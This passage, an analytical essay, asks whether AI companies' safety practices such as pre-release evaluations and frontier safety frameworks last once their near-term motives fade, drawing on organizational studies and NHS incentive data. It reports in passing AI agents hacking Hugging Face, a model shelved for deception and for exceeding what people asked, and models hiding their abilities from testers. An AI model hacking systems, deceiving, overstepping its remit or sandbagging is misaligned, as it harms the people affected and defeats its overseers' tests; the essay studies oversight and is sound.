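# Do AI safety practices adopted for near-term reasons last when those reasons weaken?

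## What does it mean for a safety practice to outlast its motive?

AI safety practices are the routines companies use to try to limit harm from the AI systems they build, such as testing a model before releasing it, telling others when something goes wrong, or limiting what people can do with the product. Most of these routines are only a few years old. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have since adopted similar rules. Hardly any laws required this at the time. Companies had other reasons, many of them near-term, such as the risk of a lawsuit, bad press, or harm to a customer. Those reasons can weaken or disappear when a court case ends, a government changes hands, or a rival releases a better model. The practice may then continue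 as before, continue in name only, or stop. The outcome matters because the worst harms that researchers fear from AI mostly lie ahead, and a practice that lapses before then won't help prevent them.

### Three practices, and the rules companies write for them

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. In 2025, several companies tested whether their new models could help a novice develop biological weapons. They could not rule out this possibility, so they released the models with additional safeguards, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recount in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

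Incident reporting means telling a regulator, other companies or the public about a harm or a near miss. TechSpot reported that in the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. That August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which deals mostly with what the company changed in response. OpenAI left its findings about the incident to a later technical report.

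A deployment restriction limits who may use a model or for what purpose, or stops the company from releasing it at all. Most are mild, such as vetting customers or closing the accounts of criminals. A severe one came in September 2026, when an evaluation led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked of it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

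Many companies now publish a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for testing their most capable models and for what the company will do when those models become dangerous. The rules usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for "Critical" skill at cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026 the company concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached that threshold, and from then on it required automated monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with access to tools.

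These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, and Anthropic still describes its own as voluntary in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation.

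### Why companies adopt them

Bengio and colleagues write that reputational, legal and commercial constraints currently give frontier companies an incentive to deploy their models safely. They mention this in passing, while explaining that a thief with a stolen model would be more dangerous than its maker because the thief doesn't face these constraints. It helps to divide the constraints more finely.

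Legal liability is the most obvious near-term reason to adopt a safety practice. If a product injures someone, a court may ask what the company did to prevent it, and a record of testing helps the company's defense. But Stelling and colleagues observe that detailed public commitments may also expose a company to legal claims. Its lawyers can therefore have good reason to want the tests done but the public commitments kept vague.

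A developer may adopt a safety practice to protect its reputation with customers, regulators and job applicants. Immediate harm to users or bystanders is a more urgent motive, and probably a shorter-lived one. For example, right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff can also push for a practice by complaining, leaking or leaving, and investors can push for one because they fear losses from a scandal.

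Another motive is the wish to forestall regulation. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust, and the number of signatories later rose to fifteen. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records that the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. That wording fits companies that expected regulation soon as well as it fits companies that hoped to prevent it. Where the wish to prevent regulation exists, it weakens both when legislators pass a law and when they lose interest, because either way there is no longer a prospective law to forestall.

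These reasons all differ from concern about later, catastrophic harm, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Someone with that concern wants the tests done whether or not a lawsuit is pending. "Near-term" describes the reason for a practice, not necessarily the danger it addresses. Most frontier safety frameworks deal with weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous AI, and Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks give less emphasis to harms that already hurt people, such as non-consensual intimate images. A company that wants to look responsible this year can therefore test for a catastrophe that has never happened. The future is most uncertain for practices like this, which address a distant danger for a near-term reason.

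Usually several motives are present at once. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten RSP in February 2026, it listed what it had hoped the original would do: make safeguards a launch requirement within a fast-growing company, encourage competitors to adopt similar rules, and produce evidence that might persuade governments to act. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices line up with Californian and European law, but it also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Within a company, the researcher who designs a test, the lawyer who approves it and the executive who funds it may each want it for a different reason. Some therefore hope that such a mixture could grow into what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, an arrangement that each party supports for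 its own moral reasons.

### Persistence, erosion and decoupling

A motive shift is a change in the reasons for a practice. A reason can weaken, as when Executive Order 14179 revoked federal AI safety requirements from the previous administration in January 2025, which reduced the outside constraint on AI companies, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A reason can also disappear, as when a company settles the lawsuit that prompted a restriction, or be replaced, as when a legal duty takes over from a voluntary promise. Finally, a reason can start to work against the practice. Under the old RSP, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have obliged Anthropic to add very costly safeguards or even to pause. Anthropic wrote the rule this way so that test results would matter, but this also gave it a reason to prefer reassuring results. Williams and Freund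 report that the company itself worried about having an incentive not to make the finding.

A safety practice outlasts its motive if it still accomplishes the same thing after the reasons for adopting it have weakened. For example, a test must still be able to catch a dangerous model, and an access restriction must still keep out the people it was meant to exclude. A practice that survives only as a name and a paragraph on a website does not count. If a company still tests its models while all its original reasons for testing remain, that is not evidence for or against persistence.

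Erosion is a gradual loss of that substance through narrower scope, softer wording, less money or less checking. Stelling and colleagues found a clear example at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" show outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. In decoupling, the formal policy stays in place while daily work departs from it. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the customary summary of test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results.

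In real cases, it is rarely this clear whether a practice has lasted. A company might keep its testing policy word for word but halve the time its testers get. OpenAI came close to this in 2025, with a far larger cut. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for later models, and Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, also reports that testing shrank from months to days. The two reports don't confirm each other independently, because both repeat one *Financial Times* article, which relied on eight people familiar with the matter, as *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) makes clear.

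If the eight were right, whether this was erosion or decoupling depends on the policy. If a company has promised a testing period, or a standard of thoroughness that its staff can no longer reach in the time, its practice no longer matches its policy, which is decoupling. If it has promised only to "evaluate" its models, it has broken no promise, and the loss is erosion. A vague policy is therefore almost impossible to decouple from, though this doesn't make it a better policy. Hours alone are also a poor measure, because automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took people weeks. It is more worrying that, according to the reporting, testers had fewer resources as well as less time, and some researchers inside OpenAI said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

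A company may also drop a rule in favor of one it considers better. The replacement should count as persistence if it does the old rule's job at least as well, preferably as judged by someone outside the company. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six. It explained in its log of changes to the RSP that a longer interval would avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (Anthropic, 2026), where elicitation means getting a model to show the best it can do. Some of the earlier evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and a weak test every three months may well catch less than a good test every six. But Anthropic had just missed its three-month deadline by three days, and a model can gain a lot of ability in half a year. The change plausibly meets the standard, but this has not been proved.

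In such cases, the resources a new practice requires give a hint. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would build beyond its Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put this more strongly than OpenAI did, reporting that the company had called the framework obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. The new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A company that replaces a rule with something that takes more resources is less open to the suspicion that it merely wanted relief. That suspicion is harder to settle when a rule disappears from view. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. To call that erosion, we would need to know whether the company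 stopped guarding against manipulation or continued under another policy.

The hardest case is when a company withdraws a promise about future models but keeps its present safeguards, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It removed from the RSP its implied commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, and it moved the strictest future security standard into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the safeguards already in use, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund stress that the old commitment always let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Anthropic now starts from a lower level of future protection than before, and will raise it if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

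Whether the policy lasted depends on which of its practices one means. The existing deployment restrictions persisted, at least for now. The promise of future restrictions eroded, losing substance in one large step. Reporting arguably grew, because the company now publishes regular assessments of overall risk.

### What a fair test needs

Showing that a practice outlasted its motive, or failed to, requires evidence of the original motive, a date when that motive changed, a measure of the practice before and after that date, and a check on whether other causes explain the result.

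Evidence of the motive is the hardest to get, because companies publish the reasons they would like people to believe. Stelling and colleagues warn that publicly scoring frameworks may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. Even an honest statement can leave things out. OpenAI attributed its August 2026 slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the test results for Astra. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI did not mention a recent threat from Bernie Sanders, a US senator. Little more than a week before the announcement, he had told AI companies to slow down or face action in the Senate. The timing does not prove that the threat caused the slowdown. OpenAI dates its conclusion about Astra to 7 August, probably before Sanders spoke, and says it paused some work directly after the incident. Most likely several reasons favored slowing down, and a public statement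 cannot show which would have been enough alone.

Memory also distorts companies' accounts of their motives. Anthropic listed its hopes for the first RSP more than two years after adopting it, in an announcement that also defends a change of course. Internal messages, board minutes and court documents from the time of adoption would be better evidence, and so would conduct in situations where different motives would lead to different actions. If a company carefully tests models that no outsider will ever see or hear about, concern for its reputation probably isn't the reason.

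The order of events can at least rule out some motives. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments, so those commitments cannot explain the six months of testing before the release. Executive Order 14179, unlike a gradual decline in public interest, has a precise date, so it can mark when the motive weakened for any practice that companies adopted under federal pressure. To show that a practice outlasted its motive, a company must also have kept it after that point when it would have benefited from dropping it.

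Stelling and colleagues offer a useful model for measuring whether a practice lasts. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria with a fixed method, then rescored the ones that changed, so readers can see exactly where xAI's or Google DeepMind's wording weakened. But they scored documents, and they say that a company's conduct may be better or worse than its text. Closer measures of the practice itself would be days of testing per model, the number of outside testers with real access, or the share of models whose test results are published on the day of release. Companies hold most of these figures, and Bengio and colleagues list how far companies keep their voluntary commitments among the gaps in the evidence.

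A practice can also shrink while its original motive is as strong as ever, because the practice has become more expensive, the company has learned that it doesn't work, or competitors are moving faster. OpenAI's shorter testing could be an example, since press reports attribute it to competition and give no sign that any earlier reason for testing had weakened. One way to separate these causes from a weaker motive is to compare companies that face the same costs and competition, where the motive changed for only some of them. Another is to look within a single company at practices that the motive never supported. If those shrank just as much, a change in the motive probably wasn't the cause.

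Anthropic's three reasons for its February policy rewrite show how hard it can be to separate a motive shift from other causes of change. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, which is new knowledge. The political climate had turned against regulation, which is a motive shift, at least for a policy that Anthropic had partly hoped would lead to laws. And the higher levels of protection looked very hard for one company to reach alone, which is a matter of feasibility. All three had built up over the same two and a half years, and Anthropic did not say whether any one of them would have been enough.

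## What keeps a practice going after its reason has gone, and what wears it away?

Companies usually have several reasons for a safety practice at once, and ending the practice can be expensive in itself. A rough rule combines these facts. A company keeps a practice as long as

*value of all its motives + removal cost > running cost*

The cost of running a safety practice includes salaries, computing power and the sales a company loses while a product waits for its tests. Ending the practice could also cost the company money, create legal problems, anger staff or damage trust. Avoiding these consequences is a reason to keep the practice.

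Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company spends 10 a year on testing its models. The tests are worth 6 as protection against lawsuits and 5 for the company's reputation, and ending them would cost 2. The total of 13 exceeds the 10 spent, so the company keeps testing. If press interest then fades and the reputational value falls to 1, the total drops to 9 and the company stops, even though the tests are still worth 6 as legal protection. If a large customer had also started asking for test results, and meeting that request was worth 3, the total would have been 12 and the tests would have continued.

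In this example, the practice outlasts its reasons because the removal cost keeps the company testing until the value of its motives falls to 8, rather than 10. Between 8 and 10, the company keeps a practice that it would not adopt today. The removal cost mostly just delays the end of the practice, because the running cost returns every year, while the company may suffer the anger of its staff only once. If that anger costs 6 and the managers plan three years ahead, avoiding it is worth 2 a year, as in the example, but if they plan six years ahead, it is worth only 1 a year.

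If a company must either keep a practice whole or drop it, the condition predicts a sudden end, because a small change in one motive can be enough to reverse the decision. But a company can also cut a practice in parts, by running fewer tests or publishing less. The condition then applies to each part separately, and a slow decline is more likely. If the motives depend only on the parts that outsiders see, the company can cut everything else and keep only the appearance of the practice.

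### What holds a practice in place

Once a company has hired people to test its models, ending the tests threatens their jobs, and they would probably also think it a mistake. They can argue, leak or resign, which makes the tests harder to end. In *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, a review of how organizational practices become permanent, Tolbert and Zucker (1994) point out that practices often spread because of "champions" with a material stake in them. After the Second World War, members of the new occupation of personnel management promoted formal hiring procedures and performance reviews. But a practice that exists in only a few organizations sometimes lasts only as long as the person in charge of it stays. An AI company whose testing depends on one respected head of safety could keep testing for years and then stop within weeks of that person's resignation.

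Routines and tools help keep a practice going in less visible ways. Once a company has paid for a test, running it again costs little, though the money already spent is not a reason to do so. Reviewing whether a routine is still worthwhile takes effort, so managers often leave it in place. New employees who never heard the original reason tend to treat the routine as a fact of life. In experiments in 1977, Zucker found that the more people treated a practice this way, the more reliably they passed it on and the more it resisted change.

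Researchers disagree about how far practices outlast their reasons. *Deinstitutionalization revisited* holds that practices people take for granted persist even when they have no technical value left. Tolbert and Zucker, more cautiously, expect a practice to become fully permanent only if few people oppose it, advocates keep promoting it, and it visibly produces the results people want. Even then, a major change in markets or technology can undo it. They cite the decline of health officers in schools after vaccines arrived, a case of a practice fading along with its purpose.

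AI evaluations don't reliably produce the visible results a practice needs to last, because a successful evaluation may lead to nothing happening. If the models change and the test does not, habit also preserves an outdated test. A test that every new model passes easily is cheap to run but provides little information. A company could keep running it for years, and an outsider who counted tests would conclude that the practice had fully lasted.

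A practice is harder to end unnoticed when outsiders have come to rely on it, such as customers who need test results for their own compliance departments or researchers who use the published figures. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations*, a classic sociology essay, that public opinion, professional training and the courts' ideas of negligence also enforce the procedures of modern organizations. The legal value of a test can therefore rise while the original reason for it fades. If most AI companies test for a danger, a court may come to regard such testing as what a careful company does, and a company that stops would then look negligent.

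But outsiders can keep a practice going only if they can see whether it is being done. Meyer and Rowan observe that accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies often accept credentials and vague goals at face value. A customer who asks for a safety report will get one, but how serious the testing behind it is depends on whether the customer, or someone the customer trusts, can tell serious testing from superficial testing.

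A legal duty adds a penalty that recurs for as long as the company fails to comply, so managers can't accept it once and then ignore the duty. It also motivates managers who don't know why the practice began. But if the other motives have faded and legislators repeal the law, the practice may end abruptly. A law that requires a document also does more to preserve the document than to preserve the work it describes.

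Finally, people can come to value a practice for itself. The psychologist Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, so a means becomes an end. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea after becoming a rich banker. A good workman does careful work when nobody praises him, and even when his high standards lose him money. Allport thought pretense could also become real, as when a professional hostess grows fond of a role she once found tiresome. Similarly, a team that a company set up mainly to impress regulators might come to care about finding dangerous models.

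Much of Allport's evidence was everyday observation, but he also cited rats that learned a habit while hungry and often continued it when full, and industrial research in which workers who had sped up for a special incentive stayed fast after it ended. Another psychologist, William McDougall, objected that if habits acquire a driving force of their own, perfected skills such as walking and dressing should have the most, yet they don't. Allport replied that the force belongs to unfinished skills and unsolved problems, and that it subsides once a skill becomes automatic.

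If he was right, functional autonomy will protect some safety work far better than other safety work. A researcher trying to work out whether a model is hiding its abilities has a problem that is never quite solved, and may keep working on it long after the company has lost interest. Someone who fills in the same incident form every month has no such motive to continue. But even the researcher needs computing power and access to the model, which an executive can take away. Functional autonomy would therefore keep staff testing on a shrinking budget, and the practice would decline as they left.

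### What wears it away

The money and time a safety practice takes show up in budgets and delayed releases, but the harms it prevents don't show up anywhere. Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, from a remark an engineer at a car company made to them. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil, and found this problem in almost every organization they studied.

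The trap works because the harm from skipping maintenance is delayed. A supervisor who skips it saves on maintenance and gets more output immediately, because the machines don't have to stop. The machines wear out only later, and during this "grace period" the cut looks like a success. Repenning and Sterman give an example in which managers need six more productive hours a week from each worker and apply pressure to get them. The workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by neglecting training and improvement. The managers credit their pressure for all six hours and so overestimate its effect by a factor of three. When output later falls, they conclude that the workers are slacking again and apply more pressure.

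An AI company that halves its testing time also gains at once, by releasing sooner. The cut hurts it only if a flaw gets through, perhaps several models later, when few people will connect the flaw with the cut. These case studies concerned quality and productivity, where neglect eventually leads to broken machines and defective products. Some AI evaluations guard against catastrophes that may be years away or may never come, so a company could neglect them indefinitely without visible consequences. I expect people would therefore notice the decline later and find it harder to reverse.

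 The exceptions in the study were companies whose leaders deliberately set aside the time that improvements had saved and spent it on further improvement.

Small departures from a rule can also change what people regard as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, a term she developed by studying NASA's decisions before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. University of Chicago Press' *The Normalization of Deviance* quotes a summary of it as people slowly reclassifying things from "not okay" to "okay". Staff notice a deviation, judge it tolerable and go ahead. If nothing bad happens, the deviation becomes the baseline for judging the next one.

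Vaughan had expected to find misconduct but, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, she found an organization that consistently followed its own decision procedure. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her as writing that NASA's engineers had joined their managers in arriving at "a definition of the situation that allowed them to carry on". An audit that checks only whether staff followed the procedure could therefore miss the problem.

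Uneventful experience is a poor guide to whether a safety practice is still needed. Suppose that skipping a certain test creates a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident with each release (again an invented figure). The chance of ten releases without an accident is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. If skipping the test were safe, the chance would be 100%. Ten releases without an accident barely distinguish the two cases, but to the people involved they may feel like proof that the test is unnecessary. People cut the practice back in small steps that each look reasonable, and an accident may be the first clear sign that they have cut too much.

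Similarly, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after missing a deadline, but it made the change openly and gave a technical reason for it. Normalization in Vaughan's sense is hard to catch because it can happen without anyone deciding to change the practice.

Decoupling, where an organization keeps a policy but doesn't follow it in its work, has a different origin. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Following such rules closely can be inefficient, and general rules often fit particular cases badly, but an organization that dropped them would lose legitimacy. So it keeps the rules formally, lets staff work out informally what to do, and avoids looking too closely at the results. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which treat patients but try to ignore information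 on cure rates. They don't regard this as fraud, since the staff may be working hard out of view to make things turn out well.

The keep-or-drop condition shows that a company can have reason to decouple even while every motive is at full strength. At the start, the company's motives were worth 11, its removal cost was 2 and its tests cost 10, so real testing left it 3 ahead. If a hollow version costs only 2 and nobody outside can tell, the company keeps the full 5 for reputation and avoids the removal cost of 2. Its legal protection falls from 6 to 2, because a court would look at what the tests involved, but the company still ends up 7 ahead. If outsiders do check, it loses the reputational value and incurs the removal cost, so the hollow version is worth nothing. In this example, the incentive to decouple depends more on whether outsiders check than on how strong the motives are.

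Some safety practices are easier to fake than others. A deployment restriction on a public chatbot is fairly hard to fake, because anyone with an account can test whether the chatbot still refuses a forbidden request. An evaluation takes place inside the company, and its quality is difficult to judge from a report. It is also a form of inspection, which Meyer and Rowan expect organizations of this kind to minimize or turn into ceremony, because inspection can expose the gap between formal policy and actual practice.

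Their essay offers propositions and illustrations but little measurement. Tolbert and Zucker also find a contradiction in it. They argue that people who take a structure for granted as necessary would act on it, so a structure that changes nobody's behavior has hardly become an institution. They noted in 1994 that researchers did not know how often daily work is decoupled from formal structures, or what such structures cost. Decoupling is best treated as a risk for practices that a company adopted to satisfy outsiders and whose results are hard to see, and not necessarily as what normally happens to formal rules.

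Competition raises the running cost of a safety practice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut, and argues that when one AI company weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. The company in the earlier example kept testing because a customer's demand had brought its total to 12, above the running cost of 10. If a rival stops testing and releases its models sooner, lost sales might raise that cost to 13. The company then stops testing too, although its motives haven't changed, and this raises the cost for the companies still testing. A practice that looks secure across an industry can therefore collapse quickly once one or two companies drop it. Perhaps more often, each company cuts its testing a little and watches what the others do. The pressure is weaker where customers will pay for tested products,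 or where a law binds all the competitors.

The last force is rewards and penalties, which can displace the reasons people already had. In the best-known example, *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied late pickups at ten day-care centers in Haifa. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child picked up ten or more minutes late. Late pickups at these centers rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16 while the fine was in force. The centers then abolished the fine, and the average over the final four weeks was about 19. Late pickups did not increase at the four centers without a fine.

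Gneezy and Rustichini first explain the result by what the fine taught parents, rather than by a price replacing guilt. The contract had never said what would happen to parents who came late, and they may have feared something serious, such as losing their place. The fine taught them that the worst consequence was a small payment, and they still knew this after the fine was abolished. A modest legal penalty could teach a rich AI company the same lesson, unless the company expected something worse to follow.

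Experiments on rewards have had more mixed results. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, pooled 142 randomized laboratory experiments. After the rewards stopped, people who had received them were less inclined to continue the task by choice (a small effect of 0.28 standard deviations). The effect was larger, at 0.48, when the reward had depended on completing the task. Unexpected rewards made no significant difference, and praise increased people's willingness to continue. Studies in workplaces showed no overall link between rewards and people's own interest in their work, but they were observational and did not test what happens when a reward ends.

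Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, examined what happens to conservation when payments for it stop. They combined field experiments in which 2,894 people who live from natural resources made choices about conservation. Payments increased conservation, and after they stopped, it did not, on average, fall below what it would have been without them. The researchers caution that the experiments may not carry over to real life.

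Whether a payment displaces people's own motivation may depend on how motivated they were before it. Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, reviewed the psychological research and found strong evidence of displacement for simple tasks that people were already keen to do. Economic studies found it for a wider range of behavior, in settings where the parties had conflicting interests. So a bonus for completed safety tests is most likely to do harm among engineers who would have tested carefully anyway. A sign of this would be a sudden fall in testing after the bonus ends, to below the level before it began. Where engineers had little interest in testing, there is little motivation to displace. On this evidence, displacement is a risk, but a less dependable cause of erosion than hidden benefits or competition.

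### Where the condition fails

The condition treats a company as a single decision-maker that weighs all the costs and benefits, but the people who bear the burden of a practice are often not those who benefit. In the example with a total of 12 and a running cost of 10, testing is worth keeping for the company as a whole. But a product manager whose bonus depends on the release date feels most of the delay and little of the legal protection. If that manager decides how long testing lasts, the company may drop it anyway. Repenning and Sterman describe factory team leaders in this position, who had daily output targets to meet and so kept the line running even when much of what it made was garbage.

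A routine can continue for years because no one thinks to make the comparison, and then get its first real review when a new finance director asks what it is for. The values also affect one another. A fine can change how people see their obligations, as it did in Haifa, so adding a motive worth 3 does not always raise the total by 3.

Conviction is the most important exception. A manager who believes it is wrong to release an untested model won't change her mind because the total has fallen from 11 to 9. Giving her conviction a value of 20 would make the formula fit, but a formula that can be adjusted to fit any decision after it is made can't predict one. It makes more sense to say that she doesn't consider skipping the test an option, much as Allport's workman doesn't consider shoddy work one. If she kept testing at a clear loss to the company, with no outsider watching, that would be evidence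 of such a conviction.

A practice that rests on a leader's conviction can survive changes in cost and publicity that would end an ordinary one. But it is only as secure as her job, and a board that wants faster releases can replace her. She may also cut the tests herself, for the same moral reasons that made her insist on them, if she decides that the world is in more danger when less careful companies take the lead.

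## What happens when a reward or a monitor is taken away?

Some of the best evidence on whether a practice lasts after a motive for it disappears comes from medicine. Health services sometimes stop paying for a task or monitoring whether staff do it. Because the date of the change is known, researchers can count how often staff still do the task afterwards. The doctors and nurses in these studies lost one reason for doing the task, but they presumably still wanted their patients to do well.

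### Family doctors and their targets

In 2004 Britain's National Health Service began paying family doctors for meeting targets, such as checking the feet of a certain share of their diabetic patients. The payments made up 20 to 25% of a practice's income under the original scheme, according to *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025). The health service later stopped paying for many of the targets.

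*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 quality-of-care targets that general practices stopped being paid to meet in 2014 with 6 that they were still paid to meet. It used records from 2010 to 2017 at 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Recorded performance fell on all 12 within a year and changed little on the other 6. The largest falls were in health advice. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had lifestyle advice on record fell by 62.3 percentage points. The share of patients with an underactive thyroid who had a thyroid test on record fell by 12.1 points, and the share of heart patients with their cholesterol under control fell by 10.7 points.

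The drop in thyroid tests is better evidence that care changed than the drop in recorded lifestyle advice, although it was much smaller. A doctor may keep advising patients to exercise but stop recording it. Laboratory results, however, enter the patient's record automatically, so if fewer appear, doctors have almost certainly ordered fewer tests. The cholesterol figure is harder to interpret because the scheme counted a patient with no recent measurement as a failure. Doctors may have controlled cholesterol less well or just measured it less often, but either would be a change in care.

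The Jersey Evening Post reported that performance on all 12 targets was still down after three years. Thyroid tests were down by 9.2%. A blood-sugar test in patients with serious mental illness was down by 37.5%, so laboratory testing could also fall a long way.

Lost income probably doesn't explain this. *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of pay-for-performance in primary care in the UK* records that the health service removed 40 targets in 2014/15 and moved most of the money into payments for each registered patient. The average practice could still afford the tests, but it no longer earned extra for doing them.

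A bigger problem is that the health service did not pick the targets at random. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) say in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* that it dropped targets where performance seemed high and stable, or that seemed less important than others. If doctors agreed that a target was less important, they may have given it up more readily than they would have the rest.

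Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016 while England kept it, so comparing the two countries gets around this problem. Morales and colleagues followed 16 measures in both countries for three years before the change and three years after. Compared with England, Scotland's performance had fallen significantly on 12 of the 16 after one year and on 10 after three. In 2013–14, 64.9% of Scottish patients with serious mental illness had a care plan on record, and by 2018–19 only 24.3% did. Blood pressure control fell by 10 to 19 points relative to England, depending on the illness. On nine of the measures, the gap kept widening each year after the first drop. But flu vaccination and the use of anti-clotting drugs for heart patients showed no significant difference after three years.

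It is uncertain how much of this affected patients. Scottish doctors can type a blood pressure reading into the notes as ordinary text, which they can still read but which isn't included in the official count. Morales and colleagues therefore gave most weight to drug treatment and blood-sugar control, which are recorded reliably, and concluded that ending the payments probably had small negative effects on actual care. Medical Xpress' *Ending GP performance pay in Scotland linked to decline in quality* (2023) quotes Kath Checkland, a professor of health policy, who saw "as yet no need to panic", because there was little evidence that the payments had worked in the long run.

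Ho and colleagues combined these results in a systematic review. Across 31 targets that lost their payments, performance was a median of 10.7 percentage points below what earlier trends predicted after one year, and 12.8 points below after three. Most of the 31 targets appear to come from the English and Scottish studies above, so the review summarizes those studies more than it independently confirms them. It is most useful for comparing different kinds of task.

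| Kind of task | Example | Median fall after one year (points) | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex task | Screening a diabetic patient's feet | 36.6 | 46.1 |
| Simple task | Recording blood pressure | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| Result for the patient | Blood pressure under control | 8.0 | 12.7 |
| Treatment | Flu vaccination | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Ho and colleagues found no correlation between doctors' performance in the year before a payment ended and the size of the fall that followed. If reliable performance had become a habit, one might expect smaller falls in the tasks doctors had been doing most reliably.

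The review also compared similar targets when payments began and when they ended. Performance was a median of 1.4 points higher than expected three years after payments began, and 3.9 points lower than expected three years after they ended. This could mean the payments had displaced some of the doctors' own motivation, a possibility the review mentions. But performance was already rising when the payments began, and on some targets it was so close to 100% that it had little room to improve, so the review may understate the original gain. Morales and colleagues cite a more suggestive case, in which screening for problem drinking in England did not improve when payments started in 2008 but fell below its 2008 level when they stopped in 2015.

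### When the payment only shrinks

An earlier study of the same British scheme found almost no decline. Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2014), in *Withdrawing performance indicators*, followed eight targets at 644 practices. The health service had stopped paying for two in 2006 and for the other six in 2011. In the following year, performance on five of those six did not differ significantly from what the researchers expected, and performance on the sixth, cholesterol tests for heart patients, was about 1.2 points lower than expected.

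The main explanation is that the doctors still had a financial reason to do the work. A practice no longer earned money for measuring a diabetic patient's blood pressure, but it still earned money for keeping it under control, and a patient without a measurement counted as uncontrolled. Kontopantelis and colleagues point this out themselves, and Morales and colleagues find that it applied to seven of the eight targets.

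The study is therefore quite good evidence about what happens when a motive weakens, but only weak evidence about what happens when it disappears. Until 2006 an average practice could earn up to £1,018 a year from two targets for patients taking lithium, a psychiatric drug. The health service then dropped one target, raised the standard for full payment on the other and cut the maximum payment to £255. Even so, the share of patients whose lithium levels doctors monitored rose slightly over the next six years, from 91.1% to 92.5%. Either a quarter of the money was enough to keep doctors monitoring, or money had never been their main reason for doing it.

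The eighth target was flu vaccination for people with asthma, and doctors went on vaccinating 78 to 79% of them for six years. Indirect payment doesn't fully explain this, because about two-thirds of these patients fell under no other paid target. New evidence had also cast doubt on whether the vaccine helped people with asthma. Kontopantelis and colleagues suggest that such tasks may have become routine and that patients had come to expect them. A practice that vaccinates its other patients every autumn also needs little extra effort to include those with asthma.

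### A trial that removed payments at random

In the British studies, policymakers decided which payments to end. Hocking, Wood and colleagues (2022) made the choice at random in *The impact of removing financial incentives and/or audit and feedback*, which studied Australian clinics that had just finished an earlier trial. In that trial, doctors received AU$5 to AU$8 for each chlamydia test of a patient aged 16 to 29, and a researcher visited them every three months with a one-page report on how many patients they had tested. Annual testing rose from 8.2% to 20.1% of these patients. The researchers then assigned 59 clinics at random to lose the payments, the reports and visits, both, or neither.

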